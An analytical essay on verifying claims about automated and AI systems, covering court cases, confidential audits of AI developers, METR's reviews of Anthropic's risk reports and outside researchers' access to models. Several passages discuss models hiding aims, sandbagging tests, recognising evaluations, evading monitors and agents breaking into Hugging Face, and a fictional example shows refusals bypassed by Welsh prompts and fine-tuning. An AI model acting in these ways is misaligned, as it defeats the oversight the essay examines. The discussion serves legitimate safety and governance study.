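Ordinary courts can also read evidence in private. In a FOIA case, the judge may examine the disputed records alone, and the person who requested them can't point out what the judge has missed. In disputes over commercial secrets, a court can reduce this disadvantage by letting one side's lawyers or experts see the other's files if they promise not to disclose them. Three cases about automated decisions show what happens when a court sees everything, part of the system or nothing.

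Dutch judges did not see the evidence withheld in the case of SyRI, a system that combined government records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes and housing, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups and others sued. The state claimed that the law behind SyRI contained enough safeguards, and that the system only compared data with fixed indicators and did not learn by itself. It withheld the indicators and the risk model, arguing that people who knew them could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also gave the judges too little information to test its description of the system.

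In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the state. The court said it could not assess whether the description of SyRI was correct. It held that the legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion into people's private lives, and that it therefore violated the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. The state did not appeal. The court noted a risk of discrimination because the government had used SyRI only in poorer districts, but it did not find that the system picked out the wrong people. The state lost largely because it asked the court to accept its safeguards without being able to check them. A logical or plausible explanation might have been enough in an American FOIA case about national security, though the court in such a case decides only whether to release records, not whether a programme is lawful.

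The Houston school district used a statistical system from the software company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with predictions. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, and it defended the system as a fair basis for doing so. SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. In a lawsuit over the system, an expert for the teachers saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

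In May 2017 a federal judge in Texas rejected several of the teachers' claims but let their main claim go to trial. The teachers argued that the district had denied them due process because they had no meaningful way to challenge their scores. A mistyped number or a fault in the code could have made a score wrong, and the teacher would never have found the error. The judge did not order SAS to publish anything. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

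This remedy answers the usual objection that transparency would destroy a company's property, because it let SAS keep its system secret while barring the district from using it against people who had no means of checking it. The remedy works less well when a public body has no alternative to the secret system, or depends on it so heavily that it will fight for years to keep it.

The European Court of Justice went further towards private inspection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated poor creditworthiness. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, but the company relied on trade secrecy, and the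 city authority responsible for enforcement refused to act because it thought the company had already complied. CK could not check this because the evidence was the information being withheld.

The European judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that a longer record at the same address would have led to acceptance. The applicant could then check the address record for mistakes without learning the formula.

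If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The decision can still favor the company. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule where it would endanger a business secret, but the judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

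The authority or court still needs the skill to judge what it receives, for instance to tell whether the formula in the file is the one the company used when it assessed the customer. The right is also limited to automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly significant effects. CK could use it to question a credit score, but nobody could use it to check a developer's claim that a frontier model had passed its safety tests.

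## Confidential audits of AI companies

A developer that won't publish its safety tests can still show them in confidence to an outside auditor, who then publishes a conclusion. The fullest plan for such audits is the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Auditors would use access to a company's internal records to check whether its statements about safety and security are true and whether its conduct meets the relevant standards.

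### From scope to published summary

Suppose the maker of Heron, the fictional model that is good at finding software flaws, says it followed its safety framework when it released the model and hires an auditor to confirm this.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit. An audit of only the public version of an AI system could find nothing wrong while the company's engineers use a stronger version internally with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is one reason they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. If an audit covers less, they want the auditors to report what they left out and why.

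The auditor then needs a standard, which for Heron would be the company's framework, any applicable law, and good industry practice. Nobody has yet written detailed criteria that the whole field accepts, so auditors have to supply some themselves. If the framework only requires "adequate" safeguards, the auditor should write down before testing what would count as inadequate, such as a tester getting forbidden help in more than one attempt in 100. This would prevent disputes after the results are in about what a rule meant, like those xAI and OpenAI had with their critics.

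The audit contract sets out what auditors may see and how they must protect it, for instance by reading secret files only on the company's premises or on company-controlled laptops. Leaks are a real risk because anyone who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

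The auditor reruns some of the company's tests, tries attacks of its own, reads the records of the decision to release Heron, and interviews staff. Interviews can reveal disagreements that are missing from the records. The auditor also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. The company should promise not to train its models on the auditor's private questions.

The company then reads a draft to correct factual errors and point out confidential material. A dishonest company could do the most damage at this step, since it might describe an embarrassing finding as a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company respond only at set points and having the auditor record the company's objections. It would also help if the auditor told readers whether removing any material affected the conclusion.

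Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, with reasons and reservations. The wording matters because "we found no evidence that the company departed from its framework" is a weaker claim than "we confirmed that it followed the framework". The public sees only a summary or a redacted version of the opinion.

### What the public should be told

If an audit reports only a pass, readers can't tell whether the auditor was strict or lax. To judge how far to trust the result, they need the details that any checkable claim should include, such as the auditor's name and the versions examined. They also need to know who chose and paid the auditor, and what the auditor asked to see but didn't get. The summary should cover any disagreements, the subject of each redaction, whether the company could have stopped publication, and how many other audits it commissioned.

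None of this would reveal how Heron works. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes don't even name the evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. A company audited at a high level may still be unsafe, because auditors could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

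| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents and key staff | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of incidents and decisions, staff from several departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples |
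| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious conflicts between the company's policies and its documents. But a company that lies carefully could also pass, so an AAL-1 audit is most useful when the likely problem is carelessness.

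At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, which can reveal whether it reported only favorable results. They also look for signs that a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and they check that the company is using the model they examined. These checks could expose a company that wrote a good policy and then ignored it. The auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

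AAL-3 auditors would watch major decisions as the company made them. They would also account for its computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave an unexplained gap. Someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to take every opportunity to cheat still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such a person, for example an official checking whether a rival country is complying with a treaty. Several teams would work independently, using hardware attestation (signed reports from chips on what they ran) and rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing.

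The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so auditors can do it now. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, where a mistaken all-clear could do the most harm. AAL-2 also lets auditors examine the company beyond a single system. The paper's estimate in January 2026 was that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. It suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain. The fees are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, so cost alone is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

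Alongside the proposal, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. Some of the paper's other authors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products and could gain work if audits became routine. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but this interest is relevant to their argument that private organisations, under public oversight, should do most of the auditing. They say governments would struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would keep power over AI from being concentrated in one place.

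### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most outside evaluation falls well short of an audit. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and tested models once instead of following a company's practices over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, has published initial best practices for third-party assessments, but taking part is still voluntary.

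METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further, and Brundage and colleagues count the first review among the earliest AAL-1 audits. It assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

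In one of those answers, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. People monitor this reasoning to catch misbehavior, and such pressure could teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of it. METR, unlike outsiders, had the opportunity to ask for details. When it did, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

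METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, a good way to catch false ones, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It agreed that the risk was very low. It found the redactions reasonable, although it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training. Those estimates were among the few redacted details that affected METR's assessment.

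Anthropic shared with METR five passages that it had removed from the public report on Claude Opus 4.6, and answered more than two dozen questions, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It had removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little harm.

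METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had serious doubts about the argument. Anthropic considered the model very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from its tests. METR called this "uncertain", partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's main evidence on how much the model could do unaided was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace a junior researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

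A third review, by METR (2026), was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen nothing else. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

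Anthropic had considerable control over publication. It reviewed the first two documents under a non-disclosure agreement before METR could publish them. It changed nothing in the 2025 review. It could also have vetoed publication of the March review, a power that METR hopes to remove in future, but the only change was that METR made one minor point less revealing. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, which made the veto less worrying because people would have asked why if the review had never appeared. METR's published criticisms also make it more believable when it agrees with Anthropic.

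METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering several developers, in which a company could leave without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out. Participants could also have confidential information removed, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot for "robust accountability".

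### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Anthropic chose its reviewer, and companies usually pay for the audits they commission. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports an experiment on industrial pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

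Since 1996, Gujarat's dirtier plants had been required to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

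The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
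- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, to see how honest the ordinary audits were. About 56% of pollution readings at these plants were actually within the legal limit, and the auditors incorrectly reported a further 29% as within it. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

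The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Assuming auditors passed every compliant reading, they also passed about 65% of the illegal ones under the old rules and 14% under the new ones, which is roughly the gap between the lax and strict auditors in the earlier numerical example. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

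Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, which suggests that accurate audits improve behaviour only where somebody acts on them.

### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

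Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. They expect the reforms to depend on each other. For example, a plant could secretly pay an auditor to lie if nobody repeated the measurements.

Some of the package would suit AI audits well. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on Heron and compare the scores. A judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is very low" would be much harder to check, because no instrument can measure the right answer a few days later. AI auditors are also less interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year, while few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer. A company may also refuse to show its secrets to an auditor that is working for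 its closest rival.

The biggest difference is that audits in Gujarat were compulsory. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure or the loss of its electricity, so it could not simply turn away an auditor it disliked, whereas in most places an AI developer still can. The trial is therefore strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can become badly biased, but it cannot reliably show how biased AI auditors are. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that at least one AI auditor is far more honest than the typical auditor in Gujarat.

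### Conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, avoid depending on any one client for much of their income, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also say an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they think this is not enough because an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be to follow the Gujarat model, with developers paying into a shared fund and an independent body assigning the auditors. Companies are instead due to hire their own auditors under the White House's voluntary accord.

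Donations only partly free an auditor from depending on the companies it reviews. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it hardly needs fees from developers. But it still needs their permission to see their files, and a company that disliked one review could refuse the next. A legal right of access would solve this. Until there is one, it would help if somebody other than the company's managers commissioned the review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not used it.

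Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Its inspections could serve the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

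### Too few qualified auditors

Confidential audits face the same problem as the oversight board that Deeks suggests: many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, but letting them audit without limits would undermine trust in the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company. Other team members could own some if they disclosed them, and a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.

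No single organisation is likely to have experts in cyberattacks, biological weapons, machine learning and corporate governance, so one proposal is for a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Training and accreditation could increase the number of qualified auditors over time. In the short run, demand for auditors may grow faster than supply, and companies that must hire one by a deadline may choose one without the skill to find many problems.

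### Findings that go out of date

A newer model can replace the one being audited before the audit is finished. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, but it had already published its test results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. A late review can draw on how the model has behaved in public use, as METR's did in March, but it cannot prevent a bad release.

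Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors might examine its management once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. They would also attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse when any condition no longer held. There is no agreement on how large a change should make a finding lapse. If the audit of Heron lapsed with every small update, the company would never have a valid audit, but a looser rule might let it turn off a safety filter and keep its certificate.

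Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed the claims that must remain true for its conclusion to cover later models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, because such a developer might supervise the model less carefully and give it more opportunities for sabotage.

### False reassurance

People often expect more from an audit than the auditor promises. In finance, many assume that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors don't guarantee this. In its March and May reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found parts of the argument weak in March and the evidence inadequate in May. A newspaper could have accurately reported that independent experts agreed with Anthropic without mentioning these criticisms.

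METR gives separate verdicts on how well Anthropic reasoned, whether it presented enough information, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and the auditor's reservations. Auditors could also put the main limitation in the same sentence as the conclusion, since companies will quote that sentence in their advertising.

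### Amodei's proposal for compulsory checks

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier developers, place evaluators inside their labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

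Evaluators inside a lab could watch events that an auditor would otherwise have to reconstruct from records. METR has tried this on a small scale. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. A permanent evaluator would see more, but might grow friendly with the staff or hope to work at the company. Rotating the evaluators and paying them from outside the company would reduce that risk.

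Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic does stand to gain, because it already submits to outside reviews and a law would force its rivals to bear similar costs. But binding those rivals is also a reason for the law because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, voluntary audits leave the public exposed to the companies that refuse them.

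A law could also lock in today's tests, and political institutions, which Amodei describes as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, might take a long time to update them. SB 53 avoids this problem by being open-ended. Legislators could require audits by statute and leave the detailed standards to a body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose.

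## Supervised access to models for outside researchers

An auditor tries to answer a set question, whether a company's claims are true and its conduct meets a standard, and then signs an opinion. A university researcher can choose the question, such as whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests less often in Polish than in English, and need not reach a verdict on the company. Both may need the developer to give them access to the model. Shevlane (2022) coined the term "structured access" for the usual compromise, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and allows particular people to use it in particular ways.

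Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. The developer needs one set of controls on who uses the model and for what, and another to stop users from copying or altering it. Shevlane was thinking mainly of ordinary customers, but suggested that academics could also study a private model's inner workings without getting a copy of it. For example, a researcher might upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run before sending back the results. If the arrangement goes wrong, the developer can withdraw access, which isn't possible once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

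Researchers choose their own questions, so they may find problems that no auditor was hired to look for. For the same reason, a lack of bad findings is weak evidence of compliance, because perhaps nobody looked for violations.

### What each kind of access can test

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary account to a desk in the developer's office. The claims below are invented, but companies make similar ones.

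| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refuses plain requests for malware | The model itself refuses, without help from a filter |
| Interface without safeguards | The filters stop most of the dangerous answers that the model would otherwise give | Nobody could remove the model's refusals by retraining it |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) | A few hundred examples are not enough to remove the refusals | The model recognises danger, and not just certain words |
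| Internal activity | The model does not register a user's political views | The developer did not train it on pirated books |
| Weights, on the developer's premises | The strongest known attacks rarely succeed | Customers use this same version |
| Training data | The developer removed recipes for nerve agents | The model therefore cannot help to make one |
| Internal documents | The safety team approved the release | The files include every bad result |

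The rows describe different kinds of access, not successive levels, so a researcher with the full weights may know less about a company's honesty than one who has read its emails. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates white-box access to the model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to data, code and documents.

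### Why outputs are not enough

With black-box access, a researcher sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous check. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. They also cannot rely on the model's explanations of its answers, because these often don't match how it reached them.

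The paper's example is sycophancy, in which a model panders to its user. A black-box tester can compare the answers that liberal and conservative users get, but can at most report that the examples looked fine. A tester who sees the model's internal activity can check whether it contains any trace of the user's politics. If a program trained to find such a trace fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, though not conclusive, since a better program might succeed.

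*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit, because its results show how the system behaves, whatever its internal workings. Black-box testing also exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because this one does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

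An experiment from November 2026 suggests that how much access, data and compute an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of the target model it could see and how many queries it could make.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access did. In the second task, a developer sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, and deeper access was decisive. The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from seeing the internal activity of just one layer, the one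 nearest the output. When the lies were of a kind the auditor had not trained on, even deeper access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.

The models in the first two tasks were far simpler than a frontier model, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. But researchers can use the result when negotiating access. If a company refuses to reveal its model's internal activity, a researcher studying discrimination might accept a much larger allowance of queries instead, though a researcher who suspects the company of faking its answers should not.

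### Claims about what a model is hiding

Some safety claims concern things a model would never show a tester, such as a hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no test of behaviour can establish such claims, however well designed. Their argument has four steps:

1. Laws and official guidance now expect evidence that AI models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control.
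2. The evidence that developers supply comes almost entirely from watching what models do in tests.
3. A model that conceals an aim during testing produces the same record as a model that has no such aim.
4. The record therefore cannot show which kind of model it is.

Seth and Sankarapu call the result "fragile assurance". A claim is fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't repeat the check or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

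The first step is the weakest. The paper surveys 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, but only four were checked against the original text. It classes California's SB 53 as a law that presumes proof of such absences, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach, follow it and summarise their results. The paper also wrongly says that SB 53 dropped civil penalties. "Demands" in the title is therefore too strong for at least one of the paper's main examples. But companies do make such claims voluntarily. For example, Anthropic argued that Claude was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, and METR doubted the argument for much the same reason as Seth and Sankarapu would.

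The best reply concerns the third step, because two records are identical only if the concealment is perfect. Suppose a model with a hidden aim would reveal it in 1% of tests. If the tests were independent, the model would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500 in a row. A clean record would then be about 150 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, which is very strong evidence that the model is harmless. Regulators accept statistical evidence like this for aircraft and medical devices, and it is unclear why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

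Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the possibilities. The more serious problem is that the tests may not be independent, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise most of them. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all 500, a harmless model is only about three times as likely as a dangerous one to produce the clean record, and another 5,000 tests of the same type would hardly change that. So behavioural tests do provide evidence about hidden aims, contrary to the strongest reading of the paper, but the risk that a model recognises them limits how strong that evidence can be. Tests that a model can't tell from ordinary use would raise that limit.

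A developer can also claim that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent a disaster even if its model had hidden aims, rather than claim that the model has none. Outsiders can test much of this claim by trying to defeat the safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu reply that it is not the claim the law requires developers to support. They may be right about some laws, but it seems the more useful claim for most purposes.

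Their own remedy is to examine the model's internals. In one study they cite, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, several teams tried to discover an aim that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while one limited to the ordinary interface failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped. A probe trained on known lies may also miss unfamiliar ones, as Goyal and colleagues found.

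Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are too immature to close the gap. They propose a voluntary trial and say that if it fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They would also revise their position if evaluators began routinely detecting hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

### One claim at three levels of access

Suppose the maker of Heron, the fictional model that finds software flaws, says that the model "refuses requests to write attacks on power stations", and a researcher wants to check this. All the results below are invented.

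She starts with the public interface, sends 600 such requests in varied wording, and gets a refusal every time. By a standard statistical rule, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 requests like hers would get an answer. But an attacker will look for requests unlike hers, and she can't tell whether the refusals came from Heron or from a filter. The company might also close her account for sending the requests.

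The company then agrees to give her a supervised interface with the filters turned off, which also shows the probability of each word that Heron might produce. She sends the same 600 requests and Heron answers 90 of them. The claim is therefore true only when the filters are on, which matters if the company sells Heron to some customers without them. The probabilities also show that, for one request Heron refused, it had a 4% chance of beginning "Certainly, here is the code". Someone who sent that request 50 times would have about an 87% chance of seeing this opening at least once. The opening might not lead to working code, but a single trial that ended in refusal would have given no sign of the risk.

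Finally, she gets access to Heron's internal activity in a secure room at the company's office. She follows part of the trial that Seth and Sankarapu propose, which uses a refusal claim as its example. She trains a probe to detect whether Heron has registered a request as dangerous, then disables parts of the model to see which ones its refusals depend on. The proposal also calls for comparing Heron with its version from before safety training, to confirm that the refusals came from that training, but the company won't release the earlier version.

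The probe responds strongly to her requests in English and barely at all to the same requests in Welsh. She then sends 200 of the Welsh requests through the public interface and gets answers to 40. The internal evidence didn't prove anything by itself, but it led her to a test that anyone with an account can now repeat. She also fine-tunes a copy of Heron on 100 harmful examples, after which it hardly ever refuses. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few examples had this effect, so the company should not rely on refusals if a thief might get the weights.

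She can say that the original claim was false, and that it would be true to claim only that Heron's public version, with its filters on, refuses plain requests in English. She still can't rule out that some other way of wording a request would work.

### Hiding the tests from the developer

The developer in this example could have watched everything she did. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this is a serious flaw in current practice, because evaluators also have secrets to protect.

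They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

> P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

In the first overlap, the evaluator needs information that the owner wants to hide from its rivals, such as details of the model's training. In the second, the owner wants to know what the evaluator is doing, partly to check that nobody is stealing or misusing the model, but the evaluator wants to hide the test questions.

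As with the government's cyber benchmark, the questions may be dangerous in themselves, and a developer that sees them could train its next model on them, even by accident. Knowing only the method can be enough to spoil a test. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to detect the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to pollute less during it. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer wouldn't need to look for such signs, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

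Most evaluators work through an interface that the developer runs and could log. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but evaluators can't confirm that they keep this promise. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Shevlane suggests that researchers upload their tools for the developer to run, which protects the model well but gives the developer the whole test.

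There are reasons to let the developer watch. After one early evaluation, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. The public also has an interest in knowing whether a test was any good. Bucknall and colleagues think that developers could instead help by providing more information about the model, and that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose tests stay secret. They also suggest a neutral intermediary with access to both sides' secrets, although developers might not want to give up that much control. Secure hardware might eventually serve the same purpose as the intermediary.

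A simpler way to help with version swapping is for the developer to give each version of a model an arbitrary label. Researchers could then say exactly which version they tested without revealing how it works, though they would still have to trust the developer to apply the labels honestly.

### Who decides, and who may publish

In most places the developer decides which outside researchers get access. Government institutes and a few non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, have had deeper access than most, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator who dislikes the terms has little bargaining power, since the developer can refuse access.

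The terms of access can be tight even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Readers can learn a lot about the agreed questions from such an investigation, but very little about anything else.

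Europe's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term, though it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. It proposes three levels of access: black-box access for minor updates, partial access to the internals for a significant jump in ability, and full access with comprehensive information for the biggest advances. This would make it harder for a company to describe a few days of chatting with a model as thorough outside testing. The Code also asks developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, to publish the criteria for assessing applications, and not to retaliate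 against evaluators for responsible testing. Academics can therefore apply without an invitation, but the developer still chooses whom to admit.

A company can also withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying its platforms, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Shevlane recognised that structured access could concentrate power in developers' hands, and suggested that governments set the rules for access or require a minimum level of access for safety researchers.

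### Legal protection and Article 40

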